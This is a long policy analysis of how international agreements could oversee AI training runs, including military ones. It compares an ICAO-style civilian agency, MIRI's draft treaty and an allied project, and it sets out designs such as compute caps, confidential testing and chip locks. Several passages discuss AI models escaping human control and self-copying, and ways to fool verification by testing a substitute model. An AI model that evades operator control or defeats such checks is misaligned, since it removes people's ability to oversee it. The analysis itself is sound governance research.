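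The civil aviation model would strengthen the home key without adding an international one. The international organization would judge whether a country's regulator was competent, but no foreign reviewer would have to approve a particular run. Belfield's proposed agency might eventually send auditors into data centres to run tests. Trager and colleagues want to avoid such inspections for the leading companies, because inspectors could learn and spread valuable technical secrets. They would rather have national regulators act as a "firewall" between the companies and the international organization.

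### Why the proposal covers only civilian AI

Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. A project must meet both conditions to be exempt, so Apertus, the language model that Swiss public institutions trained, would count as civilian, as would a military model that a company built on its own initiative. Elsewhere they write that the distinction depends on the "application context", meaning how people use the technology. The two definitions conflict when an army adopts a commercial model. The first is more practical for approving training runs, because a regulator can find out beforehand who ordered a run but not everyone who will use the result.

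Trager and colleagues exclude military AI despite recognising its risks. They acknowledge that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and may compete more fiercely than companies do, and that countries that are behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. As a precedent for such risk-taking, they cite the first nuclear test, which went ahead although Manhattan Project scientists saw a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere.

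Trager and colleagues would still start with civilian AI, mainly because private companies dominate the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. They therefore expected serious risks to appear first in civilian models. They also thought that governments were ready to regulate companies, whereas arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want negotiations over military AI to delay an agreement on civilian AI.

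A civilian-only agency might not cover the worst danger. Its proponents say governments should pursue military agreements in parallel. They also expect civilian rules to influence military AI indirectly, because armed forces depend on civilian technology. Civilian standards could become the benchmark for military systems, and inspectors could later use techniques tested on companies to inspect governments.

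The point about civilian technology has held up well, because the Pentagon's versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all derive from commercial models. The hope for a common benchmark looks weaker, because a military customer may regard some civilian safeguards as defects. The Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" from one supplier and excluded another that would not lift its restrictions on military use.

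### What the Chicago Convention leaves out

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, in about a month in late 1944. Article 3 limits the treaty to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", meaning those "used in military, customs and police services". When governments write rules for their state aircraft, their one general duty is to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft".

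Governments had already tried to identify military aircraft by their design. After the First World War, the Allies forbade Germany an air force but not civil aviation, and asked a commission of experts how to tell the two apart. The commission said this was impossible, but the Allies insisted, and in 1922 it produced nine rules. According to Milde (2008), in *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law*, a single-seat aircraft with more than 60 horsepower counted as military, as did any aircraft that could exceed 170 km/h. Many civil aircraft soon met the criteria, and governments abandoned the rules. A treaty that tried to identify military AI by a model's size or design would probably fail for the same reason.

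Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft's status depends instead on what it is doing, so the same aircraft can be civil on one flight and a state aircraft on the next. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) lists evidence to consider, including the passengers and cargo, who controls the flight, whether the crew are military and whether the flight is secret. Ownership is only one factor. In 1993 Russia told ICAO's Council that it still referred to all of Aeroflot's planes as state aircraft, but treated them as civil under the treaty because they flew civil missions.

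Governments can disagree about whether an aircraft is civil or state, as an incident in 1985 shows. American fighters forced an EgyptAir plane to land in Sicily while it was flying from Cairo to Tunis with men suspected of links to the hijacking of a cruise ship, the Achille Lauro. The pilot considered the flight a civil charter. The United States argued that the plane was a state aircraft because it had an exclusively governmental purpose, armed military personnel on board and a secret mission. Milde notes that Egypt did not take the matter to ICAO.

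A government therefore does not have the final say on whether its own flight is exempt. According to ICAO, the countries it flies over may decide for themselves. A state aircraft also needs special permission to enter foreign airspace, whereas an unscheduled civil flight generally does not, so a government with something to hide is more likely to call a state flight civil. Milde concludes that the United States did this with the executive jets it allegedly used to move terrorism suspects after 2001. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took the view in 2006 that a government that hid a flight's official purpose to avoid asking permission could not later claim a state aircraft's immunity from search.

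For AI, governments would have the opposite incentive. Calling a training run military would exempt it from review, and the government would lose nothing by doing so because a training run does not have to enter another country. Foreign governments would have little opportunity to challenge the label.

### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO audits national regulators, not airlines. Its auditors ask standard questions about eight parts of a country's oversight system, including its aviation law, the qualifications of its inspectors, its licensing and its ability to get safety problems fixed. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO reports that by January 2025 it had carried out audits or related checks in 187 of its 193 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

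If a regulator lets an operator keep flying below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO informs all its members and leaves enforcement to them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from a country whose oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. Trager and colleagues most want to copy this part of the system, because it gives considerable influence to an organization with no police force.

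ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits between 2022 and 2024. Countries scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14%) and next lowest on continued surveillance of licence holders (63.07%). An AI regulator could likewise have good laws but weak enforcement.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO deserves only some of the credit, since aircraft also improved enormously. Aviation can cope with imperfect regulators because most accidents involve a single aircraft and investigators learn from each one. If a dangerous AI model escaped human control, the first accident might be much harder to contain. Because a civilian-only audit would not cover the armed forces, a country could receive a perfect score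 even if its largest training run was military.

### Where the danger lies

Leaving out military aircraft is tolerable because ICAO exists mainly to protect people on international civil flights. Most of the risks to them come from the aircraft, crews, airports and traffic control that civil regulators already oversee. A military jet that crashes on exercise seldom harms airline passengers. The main exception is when military and civil aircraft fly near each other, and the "due regard" clause addresses that.

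Even this modest duty has been disputed. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, ICAO drafted standards for intercepting civil aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union both objected that this amounted to regulating military aircraft. The Council adopted the standards in March 1986 by 22 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, just reaching the required two-thirds majority. The United States still maintained that ICAO had exceeded its powers.

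Frontier AI resembles aviation in that most of the activity is civilian, at least for now. Companies carry out the largest known training runs, so a civilian-only agency would cover almost all of them, including those that produced the original versions of the models the Pentagon uses. But the risk from a military run extends beyond military users. A model that escaped human control could copy itself onto civilian computers, whatever its developer's reason for training it. A duty of "due regard" for civilian safety would be of little use unless it required precautions before and during training, which would amount to regulating the military run.

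The exemption could also change the balance between civilian and military work. An airline can't escape safety rules by describing its holiday flights as military, because the passengers are obviously civilians. An AI company could more easily escape review by finding a military sponsor, and the agency's import bans would not apply to the model as long as it stayed in military use.

Even a few exempt military runs could account for much of the remaining danger, and their share grows as civilian review improves. Suppose that national regulators miss one unsafe civilian run in five, as in the earlier illustration, and that nobody independent reviews military runs. If 10 out of 60 unsafe runs were military, all 10 would go ahead, along with 10 of the 50 civilian ones, so military runs would be half of those that got through. If a genuine second key cut the civilian failure rate to 4%, one military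 run among 26 unsafe runs would be enough to make up half.

### An early start or a lasting gap

The best argument for a civilian-only agency is that governments would accept it soonest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that many national AI laws already leave out defence. An agency with authority over defence would therefore ask governments to accept international limits on military AI that they have not accepted in their own laws. A civilian agency would also treat every country alike, unlike the NPT. Its standards might eventually spread to military work, since governments would be free to apply them there. ICAO's assembly already calls for state aircraft over the high seas to follow ICAO's rules of the air "to the extent practicable".

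A civilian-only agency may still take a long time to set up, even if it is the quickest option. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the organization they proposed within six months of a global summit. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals for governing computing power as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Leaving out the military removes one obstacle, but the leading countries would still have to trust one another's regulators and put their own companies under common standards.

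Critics can reply that a civilian-only agency, though meant as a first step, might never be extended beyond civilian projects. The Chicago Convention still excludes state aircraft after 82 years, and Milde thought governments were very unlikely to agree to change this. At least two-thirds of ICAO's members, or 129 of today's 193, would have to ratify an amendment. If an AI treaty included a similar clause, defence ministries would have a written exemption to defend against later changes.

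On present evidence, the case for starting with civilian AI is stronger, because companies do most of the frontier work and no international body reviews it. The case would be much weaker if a government took over the leading companies or began directing their largest training runs. That could happen within months, far faster than governments could amend a treaty.

A civilian agency need not be the only institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals combine features of ICAO, the IAEA and other bodies, and Trager and colleagues expect that separate agreements may govern military AI. But the two agreements would need to draw the same line between civilian and military runs, and someone other than the developer's own government would have to apply it. Otherwise a government could avoid both by telling the civilian agency that a run was military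 and the military inspectors that it was civilian.

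## Draft AI agreements that cover governments' own training runs

Some proposals apply the same rules to a defence ministry as to a company. The most detailed is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, and they want to halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary. Their treaty would give China a key to American training runs. Belfield would instead let frontier training continue in a project led by the US government and its allies, keeping China out but trying to reassure it.

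### What the draft bans and what needs approval

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and anyone may carry out smaller runs without telling the other parties. Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain a model that existed before the agreement.

These limits would cover most of the state-run work described earlier. Apertus and Falcon 180B would have been illegal, as would Genesis-Science-1 on either estimate given for it. The draft forbids all frontier runs, so none would come up for dual-key approval. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low partly because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 within six years, so the draft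 also restricts research into better training methods.

An army could keep using its existing models and still make some changes to them. By the usual rule of thumb, retraining a model that uses a trillion parameters on 1.6 billion tokens takes just under 10^22 FLOP. Teaching a model to refuse fewer requests might take far less, so even this draft might not cover the kind of change the Pentagon sought from OpenAI.

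### A duty on governments as well as companies

Before a run that needs approval, the government concerned must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. The report includes all the training code and data and the estimated FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing, on site. Either may refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

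The draft's wording leaves little doubt that governments are bound too. Each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and, separately, not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The duty to report covers runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". A company could not escape the limits by finding a military sponsor, as it might under the EU's AI Act. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government could not excuse a secret run by saying the model was only for logistics.

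There is no defence exemption, but the technical body can make exceptions. It may allow larger runs, or presume approval for smaller ones, for safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its Director-General. A harmless military model might qualify under the last category. However, the United States and China can each veto an exception, so neither could obtain one for its own armed forces if the other objected.

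An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is more explicit, prohibiting "civilian or military" development of AI above its highest threshold. Scher and colleagues could borrow the phrase to stop a government from arguing later that general wording was never meant to cover its armed forces. It would not stop a government determined to avoid the rules, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies "under any circumstances", but the US Congress still gave the president a right to turn inspectors away.

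Withdrawal is a bigger loophole. A party may leave with 12 months' notice if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months it must surrender or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build a military model is unlikely to do this willingly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties to such an agreement cannot halt one another's AI development, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger measure, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but left it out of the draft.

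#### The earlier version

An earlier version of MIRI's proposal is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both versions have the same FLOP limits and bind governments in the same words, but they differ on who approves training runs. Under Article IV of the earlier version, an international agency called ISIA approves them alone.

| | Earlier version | November 2025 draft |
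|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run | Staff of the international agency | US and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| If the reviewers do not answer | The run is approved after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period | The run cannot start |
| Who learns about declared runs | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who grants exceptions | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of its council | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |

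The change to the second row matters most for defence, because under the earlier version a slow or timid agency could have allowed a military training run by not responding.

### Military sites and classified data

The November draft makes one concession to armed forces. It requires continuous checks on how chips are used at any site with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At sites that are sensitive for national security, these checks may rely more on automated methods, with "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". The commentary says that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. It says the technical body must still be able to verify that nobody is using the sites for dangerous AI work, and acknowledges that unequal treatment might look unfair.

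This concession affects how closely inspectors watch the chips but doesn't change whether a training run needs approval. It is hard to reconcile with the rule that both inspectors must be physically present before training begins. A defence ministry could cite the concession to keep a Chinese inspector out of a classified data centre and still claim the right to train there. The more sensible reading, which the negotiators should write into the agreement, is that a ministry may limit foreign access only if it gives up training above 10^22 FLOP at that site.

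The technical body's staff may examine all the training data, including classified data, under supervision, with a log of who saw what and safeguards against copying. Inspectors may not take any storage devices away. If a government withholds too much, the technical body may deny the run. It may also demand copies of the model during training and once it is finished.

A defence ministry would worry about where those copies went next. Under one article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and not to "filter or withhold" any of it. If a copy of a Pentagon model counts as information, China could claim it. No military could accept the draft until this contradiction was resolved.

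The draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections for sites that a government has not declared. Any party may request an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the voting rules that make it hard for a powerful country to block an inspection.

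The Council's rules also weaken control over a run that has already started. The technical body may order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, but any Council member may veto its decisions. On this wording, the United States could veto a pause in its own military run. The article on training also does not expressly let the Chinese inspector withdraw consent during a run.

### A rival as the second reviewer

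If the Pentagon wanted to train a model, the American inspector would represent the government that had ordered the run, so the Chinese inspector would hold the only independent key. This is very different from approval by an international civil servant.

Unlike a Chinese inspector, officials at an international agency have reasons to avoid confronting Washington, because the agency depends on its leading members for money, staff and access. China would suffer too if an American military model escaped human control, so Beijing has a strong incentive to look for dangers that the Pentagon has overlooked or played down. China could also compare what the inspector saw with its own intelligence. The draft expects both countries to run such independent checks.

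The drawback is that China might refuse a safe run because the model would help American forces. Apart from the list of approved techniques, the article on training gives no criteria for refusal. A government that thought a refusal unfair could complain to the Executive Council, but the country that had refused would have a veto there. Inspectors might also hold up a run to win concessions on other issues, such as trade. Conversely, the two governments might quietly agree to approve each other's military projects, leaving everyone who had relied on them to be strict worse off.

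Each country needs the other's consent to train, so fear of retaliation should limit unfair refusals. But a country with little to gain from its own training runs would lose little if the other retaliated, and could refuse more freely.

Unfair refusals would do limited damage under this draft. If China and the United States rejected everything, the ceiling on training would effectively fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, and the agreement would still achieve its aim of halting AI progress. But a dual-key system meant to let safe frontier runs proceed would fail if the countries behaved this way. Such a system would need published grounds on which a rival's inspector could refuse a run, and a neutral way to settle disputes.

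Cold War treaties provide a partial precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of designated missile plants and weigh or scan large vehicles as they left. START I, signed in 1991, required each side to share the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. Rivals have therefore monitored each other's military work closely for years, but neither treaty let one side's inspectors decide whether the other could hold a particular missile test. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, presents such precedents as evidence that governments have done similar things to some extent, not that an AI treaty would be easy.

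Other countries would have a separate grievance. The French army would need permission from both the United States and China for a fairly small run, while France would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The arrangement is better than the NPT bargain in one respect, because the leading powers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. But they alone would control amendments and exceptions unless they chose to admit others to the Council.

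### Belfield's agency and the allied project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, the leading AI companies and US allies, which might include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and several European countries. The partners would share the cost of a very large data centre in the United States and train a frontier model there as a pilot. If that went well, chip makers might sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to no one else, so that most or all of the largest training runs took place inside it. Belfield's closest model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contribute money and get different levels of access in return.

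Allies and companies would be consulted, but Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. The project would therefore be state-run for the purposes of a treaty, and the American regulator would have to license a project led by its own government.

Belfield says little about who else would review the project. His proposed international agency would monitor individual companies and data centres for compliance with common standards, and might eventually inspect them. Belfield adds in one sentence that the agency "could oversee" the allied project, the transfer of finished models to licensed organisations in member countries, and those organisations themselves. He compares this to the IAEA's monitoring of uranium as it moves from an enrichment plant to power stations. The plan does not give the agency power to refuse a training run.

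Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and the risk of espionage. Most of the governments behind the agency would then also have a stake in the project it was overseeing, which is a further problem. They would have some reason to be careful, because an accident could harm them too. They would also have some leverage, since the Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies essential to the chip supply chain. But Belfield acknowledges that the East Asian allies rely on American protection, so they would find it difficult to walk out over an unsafe run.

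The agency's proposed mandate is more promising. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Belfield adapted this for AI by replacing the military test with a duty to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely or insecurely. An agency with that mandate would have no reason to ignore a training run just because it was for defence, or to object to a military model that was safe.

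#### Whether rivals could trust the answer

Belfield recognises that China might see the project as a threat and suggests ways to reassure it. The project could tell China when a frontier run would take place, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. It could also share edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. In time, it might become the main site for inspections like those of nuclear arms control. Belfield also argues that a joint project is less frightening than a purely American one, because no single leader could secretly plan a surprise attack with so many partners involved.

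The number of partners would make it harder to hide a run, because allied officials would know the schedule and some of them might object or leak. But China would still be relying on information that its rivals had chosen and edited. The US government could also operate a second, secret project without telling its allies. Belfield responds that the more the partners invest in the joint project, the less likely it is that one of them could be hiding another of the same size. That is plausible for the largest runs but gives little assurance about a smaller military one.

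The deeper problem is that safety evidence does not address China's main fear. One of the project's declared advantages is a clear lead over every rival. A test report showing that its model was reliable and firmly under American control might worry China more. Belfield mentions a separate treaty modelled on START as a possible solution but leaves the details for later work.

### Objections and replies

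#### Exposing secrets to a rival

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. Belfield considers the danger serious enough to keep adversaries out of the allied project. They disagree partly about what would happen to frontier AI. If nobody may do large training runs, a stolen training method is worth much less than it would be in a race. This makes leaks of commercial secrets less harmful but not leaks of military ones, since a foreign government would value classified data about weapons or spies whether or not AI progress had stopped.

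The proposals rely partly on foreign inspectors, cameras and tamper-proof seals, which have a long record at nuclear sites. They also require inspectors to verify that a classified data centre is not training a forbidden model, without learning what else it is doing, and this has no comparable record. Scher and colleagues describe research on AI verification as nascent. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with monitoring features secure enough to resist a capable government, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Until such chips exist, they would station inspectors at data centres permanently or switch off the chips already there.

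Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges. A data centre should be easier to regulate because it stays in one place. A treaty on training runs would therefore do better to focus on the data centres where models for drones and missiles are trained than on the weapons themselves.

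#### Too little political will

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or strong public pressure might change leaders' minds. This is a reasonable point about history, but it doesn't show that leaders will change their minds in time.

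MIRI's more practical proposal is to proceed in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing verification methods together. Even without a full treaty, the early stages would be useful for defence projects, because a rival is less likely to panic over a military run it knows about in advance. But the governments would have to include military systems from the beginning, because if they exchanged information only about civilian ones, they would learn nothing about whether the agreement could work for military ones, which are harder to cover.

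#### Secret training runs

The most obvious way for a government to evade the treaty is to train in secret. Scher and colleagues argue that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, and that even classified programmes will probably have bought theirs through traceable channels. Large data centres use so much power that satellites can often spot them. People who work on a secret project may also report it, and the draft would void any contract that forbade this and would offer whistleblowers asylum abroad.

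These replies are much stronger for frontier runs than for runs at the draft's limits. The authors think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. By their figures, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 16 years to complete a run as large as Grok 4's. A government could therefore break the ban with little risk of discovery, but would find it far harder to train a model at today's frontier, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation required.

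Purchase records will not account for every chip, because smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, the authors estimate. They also admit that spying on work inside military facilities may not be feasible, which makes whistleblowers unusually important there. Nobody knows how many would come forward from a classified programme, where staff have passed security checks and may regard the work as patriotic.

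If a government found a rival's secret project, the draft would allow sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centre. These threats might deter a small country, but if the United States or China carried them out against the other, that could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that cheated in either country might therefore reasonably doubt that the other would act on them.

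## Ways to put defence training runs under a second key

If a treaty exempts military training runs, it removes the international key from the runs for which the home key is weakest. If it exempts nothing, the countries with the most advanced AI may refuse to join, or may train in secret. A compromise is possible, because a government could keep a military model's purpose secret and still let outsiders see how much computing power its training uses or how it performs in safety tests. Whether this would work depends largely on what inspectors can measure without reading classified files, and most tests of such measurements on real chips date from 2026.

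### The case for an exemption

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for a defence exemption. The training data for a military model might include intercepted messages or the radar signatures of a rival's aircraft, and a foreign reviewer who saw it could learn both what an army knows and how it found out. Similar fears have blocked inspections before. According to Belfield, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, because it might expose proprietary information. A government that would refuse inspections to protect drug companies' secrets is unlikely to be more open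 about its own intelligence.

Defence ministries would also want speed in a crisis, which justifies exempting small updates but not the largest runs. An army at war might need to retrain a model overnight because the enemy had changed its jamming, and even a week's review would make the new version useless. A frontier run takes about 100 days, and planning it takes much longer, so a month's review that started during the planning might cause no delay.

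The most practical argument for a defence exemption is that governments will not sign without one. Finke adds that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and that it takes little to push a state into violation if the other members cannot stop it by technical means. Governments might therefore reveal more about their military work under an exemption they respected than under a complete rule they secretly ignored.

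### The case against one

A model that could escape human control is just as dangerous when an army orders it. A defence exemption would also attract the projects that most need review. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. A broad exemption would let that government avoid review without breaking the rules.

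If a rival such as China could not tell whether an exempt American run was producing a logistics tool or a decisive military advantage, it would probably assume the worst and use its own exemption in the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly trust can fail without inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. That programme at least breached the treaty, whereas an exempt AI project would be legal.

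The arguments for an exemption are good reasons to keep training data and the details of a model's purpose from a rival, but poor reasons to conceal that a large run is taking place. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The location of a data centre is surely less sensitive.

### Five designs

A treaty could handle defence runs in at least five ways, which differ mainly in how much the holder of the second key would see.

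| Design | Who holds the second key | What the holder sees | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | The foreign reviewers who approve civilian runs | The full application, including code and data | Train at a secret site |
| Exemption with a computing cap | An international body that counts chips | The number, type and location of exempt chips | Use undeclared chips |
| Confidential review | Inspectors with security clearances | Safety evidence and test results, under supervision | Show them a different model |
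| Independent domestic body | Officials of the same state, with power to refuse | Potentially everything | Change the law or the members |
| Shared hardware lock | Several governments, whose signatures the chips need | Only what the chips are built to report | Make chips without the lock |

#### No exemption

Under this design nobody has to decide what counts as defence, which removes the most tempting loophole. The draft treaty that would put American and Chinese inspectors on site comes closest to it, but would last only as long as the two governments kept cooperating. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, though neither could check as well as before. If an American training run had needed a Russian signature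 that year, Washington would have had to abandon the run or break the treaty that required the signature.

A right to withdraw could give governments an emergency exit. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Such an exit is better than a standing exemption because everyone can see when a government uses it. But four months is a short warning, and a government that already had the chips could start its run on the day the notice expired.

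#### An exemption with a cap on computing power

A cap would work a little like paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, since outsiders would check a quantity without asking about its military use. Choosing a quantity that is both safe and useful is difficult.

Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. This is about the speed of an H100, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts at 989 trillion. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of their capacity. The state declares 40,000 of them exempt. Together they deliver

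40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

If the state opened 60% of its chips to review, the other 40% would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours and 10^26 in about 72 days. In a year they could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4's, in private.

To keep a year's total below a chosen limit, the cap has to be

exempt chips = yearly limit ÷ (operations a second × utilisation × seconds in a year).

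One chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year on these assumptions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table gives the cap for limits across that range. The last two columns assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate that the draft treaty's commentary cites.

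| Yearly limit (FLOP) | Exempt chips now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 26 | 3 |
| 10^25 | 790 | 260 | 29 |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 2,600 | 290 |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 26,000 | 2,900 |

If the cap stayed at 7,900 instead, algorithmic progress would let those chips train a model two years and four months from now as capable as all 100,000 could train today. A treaty that restricted research might slow this. Parshall uses another researcher's assumption that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under such a treaty, and at that rate it would take a little over six years. But the restriction would have to bind military researchers too, and inspectors would find it much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

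Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and want verification to follow the frontier. That would give other countries warning and time to prepare defences. But it would not make a military model any safer if a model's ability to escape human control depends on what it can do, rather than on how far it lags behind the best models. A cap meant to prevent escape would have to shrink every year, and a defence ministry is unlikely to give up two-thirds of its exempt chips each time.

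Negotiators would also have to close some smaller gaps. An H100 works twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, so they should base the cap on the fastest number format a chip offers. The cap should also allow for runs longer than a year. Parshall calculates that, at today's rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. If a treaty slowed progress, two-year runs could make sense, and each cap in the table would have to be roughly halved.

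Armies also need chips to run their trained models, and 7,900 might be far too few for that. One solution would be to exempt more chips but make them bad at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests wiring chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the constant updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. At the speeds assumed above, a group of 128 would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 62 years to reach 10^26, so the idea suits a limit near the frontier better than a very low one.

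It also needs a very slow link, because developers can now divide training among distant sites that exchange updates only occasionally. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as a single cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, but in Parshall's simulations that limit did little to hinder cheating except at the smallest sites.

#### Confidential review by cleared inspectors

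Somebody independent has to examine a military model to determine whether it is safe, because complying with a cap does not establish that. The examination might follow managed access rules like those for chemical weapons inspections. The examiner might test whether the model tries to evade its operators' control, and could report the result as a pass or a fail.

Some of the technology already exists. In confidential computing, both sides first examine the program that will run the test. The government then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted, and the chip releases only the result, with a digital signature showing that the agreed program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions,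 and a government's hackers would be much better equipped than most attackers.

The easiest way to cheat would be to submit a safe model for testing and use a different one. Inspectors would therefore need proof that the tested model came out of the declared run. They would also need tests that reliably reveal dangerous behaviour, which would be hard to design even if the model came from a company that was hiding nothing.

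Before a run starts, inspectors also have no model to test and can examine only plans, code, data and earlier models. A sensible treaty would therefore approve a military run in instalments, with new tests before each one. On the 40,000 chips in the example, an instalment of 10^25 FLOP would take about a week.

The treaty would also have to settle who clears the inspectors. If the host's security service decided alone, it could reject anyone known to be strict. Governments could agree on a pool of inspectors in advance and allow each host a small number of rejections.

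#### An independent domestic body

A government might accept a strict reviewer more readily if all its members were citizens with security clearances. This would fix the domestic half of dual-key approval, but defence training runs would still lack international approval.

The body would need the power to refuse a run, which the American nuclear safety board lacks. The law should also bar any run from starting while the body lacks a quorum, so that a government that left seats empty would block its own project.

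Even so, a legislature could change the law, and a president could appoint loyalists. Foreign governments would see only a certificate of the body's approval. They might give it some weight if the body published how often it refused runs or demanded changes, but a rival would be foolish to rely on the certificate alone. The design is most useful alongside a cap, with the domestic body judging safety and the foreign one measuring size.

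#### Chips that need several governments' authorisation

The most ambitious design would build the second key into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that supervises it. The processor could block certain computations without a valid licence, or require a large training run to include standard safety tests. The chip's owner, one government or a quorum of states could have the power to set these rules.

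Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two ways of using such a lock. It can apply the same fixed rules to everyone, or it can let some party decide case by case whether a user's chips may run. The difference matters for defence because no army would let a rival switch off its data centre during a war. An army might, however, accept a rule that applied equally to both sides and changed only with the signatures of all or most member states.

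The voting rule would then matter a great deal. If every state had to sign, any of them could block an update that tightened the limits as algorithms improved. If a large majority were enough, a country's military chips could become subject to rules it had voted against. It would be hard to persuade a defence ministry to accept either arrangement.

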